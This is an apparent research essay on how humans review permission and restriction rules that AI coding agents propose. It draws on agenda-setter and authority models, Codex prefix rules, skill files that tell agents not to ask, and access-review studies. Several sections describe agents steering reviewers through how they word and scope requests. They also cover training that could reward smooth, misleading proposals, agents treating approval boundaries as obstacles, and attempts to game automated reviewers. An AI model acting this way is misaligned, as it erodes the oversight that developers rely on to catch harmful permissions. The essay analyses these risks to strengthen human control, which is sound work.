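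If 15 of the fifty rules are wrong and spread evenly through the list, a reviewer who catches 49% of them throughout will stop about seven. If the catch rate instead starts at 49% and falls steadily, in the same proportion as among Anthropic's testers, it ends at about 14% and the reviewer stops about five. The reviewer would then be unlikely to catch D if it came near the end. This rough estimate probably exaggerates the decline, because reading fifty different rules is less monotonous than approving fifty commands in the middle of other work. But it leaves out the possibility that the reviewer might give up after ten rules and accept the rest together.

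With a batch, the developer can set time aside for the review and notice when two rules conflict or when several depend on the same doubtful assumption. Splitting the fifty rules over ten days would allow some recovery overnight, but each group of five could arrive while the developer was busy with something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

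## How writing the proposal gives the agent influence

An agent can influence which rules take effect without deceiving anyone, because it decides what to ask, how to word the question and how much each rule covers. The billing agent asked about the size of a single refund but not about the total refunded on an order. It stated that discounts apply after tax, when it could have asked whether the company wanted them applied before or after. It also requested permission to run any Python command, based on a log of approved test scripts.

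Two models from outside AI research help explain how much influence an agent gains by writing the proposal. Both assume that people reason well, so the influence they describe would remain even if reviewers were never tired or biased.

### A choice between the proposal and nothing

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the official doesn't control, such as zero or last year's amount. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the residents will accept.

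Suppose the residents all want to spend $10 million on schools and dislike overspending and underspending equally. If rejection would leave the schools with $6 million, residents will accept anything up to $14 million, since that is no further from their ideal. The official therefore proposes $14 million and gets it. If rejection would leave $9 million, the official can get only $11 million, but if it would leave $2 million, the official can get $18 million. If rejection would leave $10 million or more, residents will reject any increase.

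The residents never make a mistake in this example. They get a budget they don't want because nobody offers them the one they do want. The worse the alternative is, the further the official can move the outcome. The official may also be sincere. Romer and Rosenthal have in mind someone like a school superintendent who believes the service deserves more money.

Proposal D, the permission to run any Python command, can succeed for the same reason. Suppose prompts about Python commands take up 60 minutes of a developer's time each month, mostly for one test script. A narrow rule could let the agent run only that script, though a little risk would remain because the agent might edit it. The table gives the developer's estimate of each risk in minutes so it can be added to the time lost.

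| Option | Lost to prompts | Cost of added risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Allow the one test script | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Proposal D | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The developer would choose the narrow rule if it were available. If the agent offers only D, accepting it is better than having no rule. But if the prompts took only 30 minutes a month, the developer would refuse D, because the risk would outweigh the time saved.

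Besides affecting attention, unnecessary prompts strengthen the agent's position. Romer and Rosenthal show that most residents can be better off if an official may raise some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with having no service at all. Similarly, a developer who lets the agent take harmless actions without asking has less reason to accept a dangerous permission.

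OpenAI's data suggest how much the fallback can improve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. When a second agent reviewed them instead, three interrupted the user. A developer who expects three interruptions has little reason to accept D, although this benefit depends on the second agent's judgement. In tests, the second agent stopped about 90% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

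The comparison with a referendum has limits. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Residents can't put their own budget on the ballot, but a developer can write a narrower rule or ask the agent for one. The agent's monopoly therefore depends on the developer's reluctance to do that work. This reluctance can matter, since participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to supply the right ones. Offering rival rules would weaken the monopoly directly.

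An agent can also return with further proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the outcome of earlier votes. In many cases, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters anticipate her later proposals. The result concerns groups whose members want different things. A single reviewer who judges every step correctly would never approve a change for the worse, so the result is more relevant to a company where several people vote on the agent's rules.

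### Why an uninformed superior says yes

The developer in the table knew what each option would cost, but many reviewers don't. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains what can happen in that case by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some projects would be very harmful, so neither wants to pick one blindly. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. If the superior learns this, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because it will probably suit her reasonably well and her own guess could be disastrous.

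The superior would have accepted whichever project the subordinate recommended, so her approval is rubber-stamping, a word Aghion and Tirole also use. Still, accepting his recommendation is the best she can do with what she knows. She keeps formal authority, while he has real authority.

The model also shows what investigating is worth to the superior. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, α the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and e the probability that the subordinate is informed. If she stays uninformed, she can expect αeB, so becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B.

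Suppose B is 100 and e is 0.9. If the subordinate's aims only partly overlap with the superior's, so that α is 0.5, becoming informed is worth 55 to her. If α is 0.9, it is worth only 19. If she could learn everything at a cost of 30, she would investigate in the first case but not in the second. She therefore has less reason to check as the subordinate becomes more competent or shares more of her aims. If AI agents improve in these ways, their reviewers will also have less reason to investigate, even if the reviewers remain as attentive as ever.

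Aghion and Tirole add that a superior with too many decisions or too little time loses real authority. Their example is the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it is submitted. A developer who first hears of fifty rules after the agent has finished its study is in much the same position.

With Proposal C, a developer who doesn't know the company's tax policy has formal authority over the rule, but the agent has real authority. An accountant who knows the policy would have both.

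The argument for rubber-stamping depends on the subordinate's favourite project being acceptable to the superior on average. It is much weaker for Proposal D, because one deleted customer database could outweigh the benefit of many sound permissions.

An uninformed superior can still have some power in such a case. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the plausible projects would harm her, and the subordinate can give her verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules that project out. A developer who knows little about Python could likewise refuse D until the agent showed that no command D covers could delete the database. The agent couldn't show this, because some of those commands would delete it.

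The model also predicts that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's will withhold information, which he can do without lying. He does better by not making her investigation easier, because she may overrule him if she is informed.

Part of the theory probably doesn't apply to AI agents. In the model, a subordinate investigates more when his superior is less likely to overrule him, so the superior's ignorance has a benefit. An AI agent's effort depends more on its training, instructions and computing time, so a company shouldn't expect better proposals just because its reviewers check less.

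### How Codex chooses the scope of a permission

When Codex asks to run a command outside its sandbox, it can attach a standing rule that covers every command beginning with the same prefix. Software originally derived the prefix mechanically from the command. In January 2026, Dylan Hurd of OpenAI changed this to "let the model decide", according to a note in *codex-execpolicy*, part of a copy of Codex's source code.

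The model also writes the question that the user sees. Under its instructions, as revised in February (Hurd, 2026, *fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak*), the model should write a short question, such as whether the user wants to install the project's dependencies. If it suggests a rule, it should choose one that will let it carry out similar requests later without asking again. The rule should be "categorical and reasonably scoped" and should rarely be the entire command.

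Even before the February revision, the instructions barred rules for destructive commands, such as the one that deletes files. The revision made the suggestion optional and added the warning against prefixes as broad as "python3".

These aims conflict. Suppose Codex wants to run "python run_tests.py --module refunds". A rule for "python" would prevent the most future requests, but the instructions exclude it. A rule for the entire command would be the safest, but Codex would have to ask again to test another module. A rule for "python run_tests.py" is a sensible compromise. The model has to find a compromise like this for each command, and the user sees only the result.

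Even a prefix that looks moderate can cover many commands. In an example from Codex documentation hosted by Mintlify, Codex asks to install the package "express" and proposes a rule for "npm install" that would let it install any package, including a malicious one. The program showing the request can return five answers: accept the command, accept it for the session, accept it with the proposed rule, decline, or cancel. None of these lets the user accept a narrower rule.

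The user is still better off than the residents in the referendum, because the user can accept the command once and get the immediate job done. But the request offers only one standing rule, and a user who wants a different one has to write it separately. OpenAI advises users to review a suggested prefix carefully. Its format for written rules can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which would help with this. The request in Mintlify's example includes the command, the folder it would run in, a reason and the proposed prefix, but no such examples.

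A later change dealt with suggestions that were too narrow. One of OpenAI's models often proposed a rule that wouldn't have approved the command on the screen. Hurd wrote in a February note in *Agent IDE*, from the same copy of the code, that Codex would stop showing such rules, though he expected this to produce more overly specific suggestions. The change ensures that a rule is broad enough to be useful. D would pass that test, because a rule for "python" covers any Python command.

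OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow prefixes such as "cargo test", which runs a project's tests, over broad ones such as "python", and warns that broad rules often erase the boundary that review is supposed to protect. But Trębacz and colleagues describe a pressure towards broad rules. They write that because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, the agent is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

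They don't measure how strong this pressure is, but they report that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file allowed a command that starts Codex with its approvals and sandbox turned off. Trębacz and colleagues say frustrated users write such rules, but they don't say whether Codex suggested any of them. People grant permissions like D without much persuasion, so it is hard to tell how much the agent's suggestions add.

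### Could training reward requests that are easy to accept?

Mitchell and colleagues warn that the agent's influence could grow if its training rewards approval. A tired reviewer quickly accepts a fluent explanation, even for a plan that a rested reviewer might reject after examining it. If every approval counts as a success in training, the next version of the agent will write smoother proposals, and its reviewers will check even less.

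Nobody has to intend this outcome. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it can arise whenever approval, which is easy to count, diverges from the developer's goal of correct action that somebody has examined. They compare it to reward hacking, where a system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In this case, the system does so by exploiting the human reviewer.

An agent could learn this without learning to lie. It could describe D as "Allow Python commands in this project" or as "Allow the agent to run any program, including one that deletes the database". Both descriptions are true. If tired reviewers approve the first description 95% of the time and the second 60% of the time, training that rewards approvals will favour the first.

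This argument is speculative, and the evidence supports only parts of it. Reviewers appear to become less careful over a long session. AI developers commonly train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite sources showing that companies often evaluate agents by users' behaviour. They also cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily.

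*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides the closest measurement of what such training does to a model's language. It compared a language model before and after training on human feedback. The share of answers that received the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the study's three sets of tasks, all four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

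That result makes the loop more plausible, because ratings and misleading language increased together. But the study didn't examine agents' requests for permission or compare tired evaluators with rested ones, and no experiment has yet followed the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for the loop in real use by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

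The loop also depends on how AI companies train future agents. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from AI systems, which they think makes human feedback less able to correct a model's faults. The same shift could weaken the loop, since tired users' approvals would count for less. But an AI judge might have its own blind spots, which an agent could learn to exploit. OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game its automated reviewer and interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report how often such attempts occur.

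### Instructions that remove the question

Sometimes an agent never asks the reviewer a question because a file it has loaded contains an instruction not to ask. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million English-language skills, which are reusable files of instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. About one in 17 contained a line that loosens human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without confirmation. Lines that tighten oversight were more common, appearing in about one in six.

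In a sample that Sanko and Tian checked, 70% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally. A few changed what counts as approval by treating the user's decision to run the skill as consent to what followed. Most loosening lines seem to exist for convenience, and the researchers found no sign of intent to harm.

A small number of authors can affect many users this way. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families. Among the families with lines that loosened oversight, 2.4% accounted for half of all copies. People who edited their copies rarely changed the lines about oversight.

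The study measured what the files contain, not whether agents obey them. Its figure of one in 17 is probably too low, because the search missed many ways of phrasing such an instruction. It also didn't examine rules that agents propose, but these instructions could end up in them. An agent that studies a company's files to infer its conventions might find "push without confirmation" in a skill that somebody copied from the internet, and propose it as a permitting rule. The reviewer would then see a proposal supported by the company's own files, even though nobody at the company had decided to allow pushing without confirmation.

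## What an approved rule does afterwards

After a reviewer approves a rule, the company still has to put it into effect. It can add a sentence to an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. It can also have software check the agent's actions against the rule. The model may overlook or set aside a written instruction, but a software check applies regardless.

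The difference matters most for restricting rules. If Proposal A, the limit on refunds, is only a sentence in a file, it protects the company only when the agent follows it. Proposal D, the permission to run any Python command, goes into the settings that determine when the agent must ask, so every matching command then runs without a prompt. A bad permission can therefore work more reliably than a good restriction that depends on the agent's compliance.

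### Rules as advice

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of instruction files. It covers 300 standard programming tasks and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers kept such files. Four agent-model pairs attempted each task both without a file and with one the agent had written. On the new tasks, the pairs also made attempts with the developers' file.

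Neither kind of file changed the agents' success rate by a statistically significant amount. The agents' own files lowered the success rate slightly on average and raised costs by 20% to 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate slightly and did significantly better than the agents' files.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. A wrong rule in such a file would presumably change their work too. Instruction files can still be useful despite the result, because a solution can pass its tests and still break a company's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend the files for unusual practices that an agent couldn't learn from the code.

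*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success, in 288 runs with newer models. The study was small enough to miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. A side result shows how advice can work in part. One project's file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. Only a few tasks contributed to this comparison, so the difference could be due to chance, but the agent kept starting the full suite even with the warning.

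### Rules as checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns the sentences in an instruction file into programs. For example, Microsoft's instructions for its code editor VS Code forbid the command "npm run compile". If an agent tries to run it, a small program placed in front of the real command stops the agent and displays the rule. Other checks search the code for forbidden patterns or trace which parts of a project depend on which. Where a rule calls for judgement, a language model looks for violations but can only issue a warning.

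Sharma tested the system on 300 programming tasks. When the agent had only the instructions in its prompt, 67.0% of its finished changes contained no violations. With ContextCov's checks, 88.3% contained none, and the agent also solved slightly more tasks. But Sharma counted violations with ContextCov's own checks, so the figures measure how often the agent satisfied those checks, which may not match what the people who wrote the rules wanted.

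The software enforces a program that a language model has written from the sentence the reviewer approved, and the two can differ. A check for Proposal A might also block a goodwill payment that support staff add to a refund. To measure that difference, Sharma ran ContextCov's checks on existing code and had people examine 384 of the reported violations. About 83% were real, so roughly one in six was a false alarm. Developers can read and edit the checks before using them, but this is a second review, and code is harder to judge than a sentence.

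ContextCov deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly. The rule "Use pnpm", which names a tool for installing JavaScript packages, blocks three rival tools everywhere, even if its author meant it for only one folder. This is defensible for rules that restrict, since a person can add an exception when a check blocks legitimate work. For a rule that grants permission, it is more cautious to assume a narrow scope.

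Software can also fail to recognise an action that a rule covers. Yan built a prototype in which a language model sorts an agent's tools into categories such as deleting or spending, so that a person can write one rule for each category. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the prototype failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A user who forbids all deletion could therefore still have an agent with access to a tool that deletes.

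### How much real rules permit

Most permissions that people write for coding agents are very broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. In addition to the 43% with interpreter rules like D, another 5% allowed every command. If all three figures are shares of active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people who had written such a rule had in effect allowed anything. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

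About 62% of users had also either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with those checks off. Trębacz and colleagues note that the OpenAI staff who allowed every "python" command were letting Codex run those commands outside its sandbox.

An agent that studies a company's settings for conventions may therefore find D already there, and could reasonably infer that the company accepts it.

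The company that makes an agent can change what a rule does after a user approves it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the software ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, while narrower permissions still let commands skip the automated check. The settings file stays the same, and the broad rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. A developer who approved a broad rule months ago could therefore reactivate it without remembering that it exists.

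### Rules that postpone the decision

Yan's experiment is the most direct comparison of standing rules with approval of single actions. In it, 113 US residents who didn't work in software each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, which went beyond what the user had requested. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

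One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection against overreach. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the required actions in every group.

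Writing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. After subtracting the time spent on the rules, the net saving was only about 13 seconds, which could be due to chance.

The rules offered little protection because most of them only required the assistant to ask a person first. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. A person approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

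| What the rule did with an overreach action | Actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask": the user decided at the time | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| "Allow": ran automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| "Never": blocked automatically | 31 | 0 | 31 |

It is harder to explain why people with "ask" rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, while those who decided every action approved 40%. Selection could explain part of the gap, because people who strongly objected to an action may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt about it. But it can't explain all of it, since 60% of all overreach went ahead in the rules group, counting the actions the rules settled. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't confirm this.

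In hindsight, "ask" was sometimes a poor choice. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking any required action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that every attempt would be overreach. In the other categories, a "never" rule could also block required actions, and such rules blocked 11 in total.

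Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups. A reviewer's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that a rule protects anything.

The study provides limited evidence about agents' proposals for two reasons. Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more participants only for the rules group. The result doesn't depend on these later recruits, since the gap was 25 points among the 94 people in the original sample, though only 16 of them had written rules. More importantly, users wrote the rules themselves, in four broad categories, without a suggestion from the agent. An agent might propose narrower rules that people are willing to settle in advance. Yan suggests that repeated approvals of messages to one recipient could lead an agent to propose a permission for that recipient only, but hasn't tested the idea.

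A reviewer may also overestimate a proposal such as "Ask before spending money", which protects the company no better than the later prompts do.

### One decision or two hundred

Suppose a rule would permit 200 future actions, two of them harmful. If the reviewer has a 49% chance of refusing the rule, which was the catch rate for wrong assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, there is a 51% chance that both harmful actions run, for an average of 1.02. If the agent instead asks about each action and the reviewer catches 5% to 14% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, an average of 1.72 to 1.90 harmful actions run.

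That comparison assumes that refusing the rule stops the actions. In practice, when a reviewer refuses a permission, the agent usually goes back to asking for approval, so the harmful actions the rule would have allowed probably run anyway.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run, on average |
|---|---|
| No rule, 200 prompts | 1.72 to 1.90 |
| One review, and refusal stops the actions | 1.02 |
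| One review, and refusal brings back the prompts | 1.86 to 1.95 |

Proposing the rule is therefore slightly worse than leaving the prompts alone, unless a refusal leads to something safer than more prompts. For Proposal D, that could be a rule for one test script and a block on everything else.

These figures only illustrate the logic, because the catch rates come from different tasks. The 49% rate is for conditions that were too strict, whereas D is too loose. Since nearly half of Claude Code users have written rules like D, the catch rate for such a rule may be far below 49%. But the testers' 5% to 14% may understate the rate for developers protecting their own systems.

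Using Yan's result for single actions would reverse the order. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of overreach. At that rate, an average of only 0.8 of the two harmful actions would get through. But they were judging 18 everyday actions, and a request to read private messages is easier to recognise as a problem than a harmful line in a long command.

A rule also concentrates risk, which the comparison doesn't show. If D stays in force for 2,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, all 20 depend on the same decision. Individual prompts may be a weak safeguard, but after the first visible accident the user has a reason to look harder at the next prompt, whereas under D there are no further prompts.

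### Reconfirming old permissions

Companies already reconsider permissions that are in force through access reviews, in which managers or system owners periodically go through employees' access rights and confirm or revoke each one. Financial and health regulations often require these reviews. In a large organisation, hundreds of reviewers may share several hundred thousand decisions. The evidence concerns employees' permissions, but the reviewers are in a similar position to a developer reconsidering an agent's permissions.

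Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about these permission reviews and found difficulties that included the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews and the many exceptional cases. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, adds that a manager may not understand what a permission allows and that revoking it can interrupt somebody's work, which makes it easier to confirm the permission than to revoke it.

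Reviewers also risk more by wrongly revoking a permission than by wrongly confirming one. As Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, a wrongly revoked permission soon leads to a complaint, and the reviewer alone is responsible. A wrongly confirmed one may go unnoticed, and everyone who confirmed it earlier shares the blame.

Reviewers in one real organisation revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they examined (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021, *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, cited by Baumer and colleagues). Baumer and colleagues also interviewed ten specialists, who estimated that about 23% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. If that estimate fitted this organisation and every revocation was correct, the reviewers caught about 5% of the excessive permissions. The estimate could be well off for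 any one company, but even if only 10% of permissions were excessive, the reviewers caught at most 12% of them.

People can do much better with the right information. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students a fictional marketing department with 160 permissions, half of them excessive, and a document describing each team's work. After the students' review, 22% of the remaining permissions were excessive. Given how many permissions the students revoked, they caught roughly three quarters of the excessive ones. But they had no colleagues to inconvenience and saw far more errors than a manager normally would. Preselecting "revoke" on every line led to more revocations but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

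A better review screen may mainly save time. Jaferian and colleagues designed one based on their interviews and tested it against two commercial systems with 340 people. Their screen made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

When D comes up for reconfirmation, the developer will probably remember that nothing has gone wrong and that refusing it would bring back the prompts. These are reasons to confirm D, but they don't show that the permission is safe.

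### Ageing and expiry

A rule that was right when somebody approved it can become wrong. Groll points out that access rules go out of date as staff change jobs and as application functions and legal requirements change. By the time order numbers outgrow Proposal B, the person who approved it may have left. Anyone who edits a test script, including the agent, immediately changes what a permission to run that script allows.

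An expiry date ends a rule unless somebody renews it. This suits permitting rules, because when one lapses the agent has to ask again. It is dangerous for restricting rules. If rule A lapsed while the reviewer was on holiday, the agent could write code that refunds too much, and nobody would be warned. A restricting rule should instead have a review date and stay in force until someone decides otherwise.

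How often a rule is reviewed should depend on the damage it could do. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, gives the example of checking high-risk access every quarter and read-only access once a year. It also describes reviews that begin automatically when someone's role changes. Similarly, a change to the test script could suspend the permission to run it, and B could come up for review when order numbers approach nine digits. These reviews have an advantage over scheduled ones because the reviewer has something new to consider.

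If renewal becomes routine and reviewers renew nearly everything, as they did in the organisation that revoked 1.2% of permissions, expiry dates won't help much and will mostly add work. Expiry most clearly helps with permissions that nobody needs any more, because they lapse without anyone having to judge them.

Enforcement can also expose an outdated restriction. Sharma argues that when a check blocks an agent, the developer finds out that either the action or the instruction is wrong, and that correcting either one improves the project. This would work well for B, because a blocked order with a nine-digit number makes the mistake obvious. It can't work for D, which never blocks anything. It also depends on the developer being able to tell whether the action or the instruction is wrong.

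### When a bug becomes policy

Before anyone approves Proposal C, applying discounts after tax is a bug that any programmer might notice and fix. Approval makes it company policy. If C goes into an instruction file, the agent will tend to do the same in new code. If C is enforced by software, the software will reject the fix.

Suppose an accountant notices the overcharge and asks the agent to correct the calculation. The agent finds an approved rule that forbids the change. A developer then has to choose between the accountant's request and a rule that a colleague accepted, perhaps two years earlier. If the developer assumes the colleague consulted the tax department, the developer keeps the rule and the bug remains.

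Sharma suggests that an agent could propose changing the instructions when a rule is badly written. That might rescue the accountant's correction. But the agent would be asking to loosen a constraint on its own work, and it might make the same request whenever a sound rule got in its way. The reviewer would have to tell justified requests from unjustified ones while knowing no more about the tax policy than before.

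Periodic review is unlikely to remove C either. By the next review, the agent will have written more code that follows the rule, and more invoices will match it. An agent that studies the codebase afresh will find all of this, along with a record of human approval, and could propose C with greater confidence, even though everything that supports the rule goes back to one programmer's mistake. If an origin field showed that C came only from the code, the accountant would have good grounds to overrule it.

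## Ways of asking that keep the decision with the human

An agent that has inferred a rule can enforce it, drop it or ask a person about it. Asking takes the person's attention and can make the outcome worse, because reviewers reject sound rules as well as wrong ones. Some rules therefore aren't worth asking about, and for the rest the agent often needs a better question than "Confirm?".

### When asking is worth it

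Let p be the chance that a rule is right, B the benefit of having a right rule in force, and L the loss from having a wrong one in force. Let h be the reviewer's catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Compared with having no rule, the three options are worth, on average:

- Adopt without asking: pB − (1 − p)L
- Drop: 0
- Ask: p(1 − f)B − (1 − p)(1 − h)L, minus the cost of the reviewer's attention

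Asking the human about a proposed rule is better than adopting it without asking when the harm prevented, (1 − p)hL, exceeds the benefit lost, pfB. Asking is better than dropping the rule when the benefit from sound rules the human approves, p(1 − f)B, exceeds the harm from wrong rules the human approves, (1 − p)(1 − h)L. If we ignore the demand on the human's attention, asking is therefore the best option only when L/B lies between pf/((1 − p)h) and p(1 − f)/((1 − p)(1 − h)).

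The table assumes that 80% of proposals are right. The first row uses the rates Kaufman and Murali measured, and the second uses the earlier guess about a developer who owns the code.

| Reviewer | h | f | Asking is best when L is | Most that asking can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average programmer in the experiment | 49% | 26% | 2.1 to 5.8 times B | 0.18B |
| Hypothetical owner of the code | 75% | 10% | 0.5 to 14 times B | 0.52B |
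| Someone who rejects 10% at random | 10% | 10% | Never | 0 |

For the average programmer, the company should adopt a rule without asking if the loss from a mistake would be less than about twice the benefit, and drop it without asking if the loss would be more than about six times the benefit. Asking is worthwhile only between those limits. If h is no higher than f, that range disappears and asking is never worthwhile.

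The last column is p(h − f)B, the gain from asking when L is four times B and the company would otherwise be indifferent between adopting the rule and dropping it. If a correct rule saves an hour of work, asking the average programmer gains at most 11 minutes, well over the two minutes a review takes. If the rule saves only ten minutes, asking gains less than two minutes and isn't worth the interruption.

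Proposal D, the permission to run any Python command, falls outside the range at the other end. If the loss from a wrong permission is 100 times the saving from a right one, the agent shouldn't ask even the owner in the table to approve it. Asking would be better than dropping the proposal only if a reviewer with the same false rejection rate caught more than 96% of wrong permissions. The agent should drop D and look for a narrower permission with a smaller possible loss.

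The 80% figure is an average, and an agent that could judge each case separately might ask fewer questions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected decisions from 205 people about which personal data an AI assistant could share, and trained a model to predict such decisions. The model was right 85.1% of the time. When it made only confident predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time but left many decisions without a prediction.

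But the model predicts people's answers, and the participants often granted too much or too little. If someone approves every prompt, an agent could predict with great confidence that they would approve D. That confidence justifies skipping the question only if the person's answer would be a good guide to what should happen.

### Asking only about what would change the plan

A question is also wasted if no answer would change what the agent does. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents an early method for avoiding such questions. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some of those also require moving a box. The robot doesn't know which of these things its user would mind.

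The robot treats everything it is unsure about as forbidden until the user permits it. It then works out its best route for each possible combination of permissions. If none of those routes would move a box, the robot has no reason to ask about that box. In the example, this eliminates questions about one of the three boxes and one of the three doors.

If the robot may ask about only a few of the remaining items, it chooses by regret. The regret of a question is how much worse the robot does after asking it than it would have done after asking the best alternative. Since that depends on what the user would permit, the robot looks at the worst case for each question and picks the question whose worst case is mildest. In symbols, Q is the set of things the robot asks about, C is the set of things the user would permit, and u(Q, C) is the value of the best plan that changes only things in both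 sets. The robot chooses the Q that minimises

max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where Q′ is any other question of the same size.

Suppose the robot's trip takes 10 minutes across the carpet, 20 through the door if it can also move a box, 30 through the door and around the boxes, and 60 by a detour that needs no permission. The robot is allowed to ask about only one thing.

- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids crossing it but would have allowed the door. The robot takes 60 minutes when it could have taken 30, so the regret is 30.
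- If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids opening it but would have allowed the carpet. The robot takes 60 minutes instead of 10, so the regret is 50.
- If it asks about the box, the regret is also 50, because moving the box is useless without opening the door.

The robot should ask about the carpet. If it could ask about two things, it should also ask about the door, which would reduce the worst regret to 10.

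Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms. Its advantage over simpler ways of choosing was greatest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant items. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they considered an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

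The billing agent should ask only questions whose answers could affect its work. If the task is to repair a refund screen, it should ask about the limit on refunds but not about Proposal B, because no answer about the length of order numbers will change the code.

The method can't be applied directly to coding agents, though. The robot has complete information about the items in the room and the consequences of moving them, while a coding agent may never come up with the limit on total refunds. The simulated user also always answered correctly. And because a standing rule applies to later tasks, the agent would have to account for likely future tasks as well as the current one.

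### Restrict first, permit later

The robot starts by assuming that anything uncertain is forbidden. This suggests treating rules that restrict an agent differently from rules that permit it to do more. An agent could follow a new restriction provisionally, before anyone has reviewed it, but gain no new permission until a person grants it.

Under Proposal A, for example, a refund never exceeds the original charge. While this rule is provisional, the agent declines to write code that would break it. If the company sometimes adds a goodwill payment to a refund, the rule will eventually block a change that allows one, and the agent can then ask about that actual payment. Little is lost when a wrong rule is discovered quickly and takes five minutes to lift, so by the calculation above, adopting such a rule provisionally is often better than asking about it first.

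This works for rules that make the agent stop, but not for Proposal C, which says that the system applies discounts after tax. C tells the agent how to write new code, so following it provisionally would spread the bug without blocking anything. A provisional rule such as B also shouldn't go into the company's own software, where it could eventually turn away customers.

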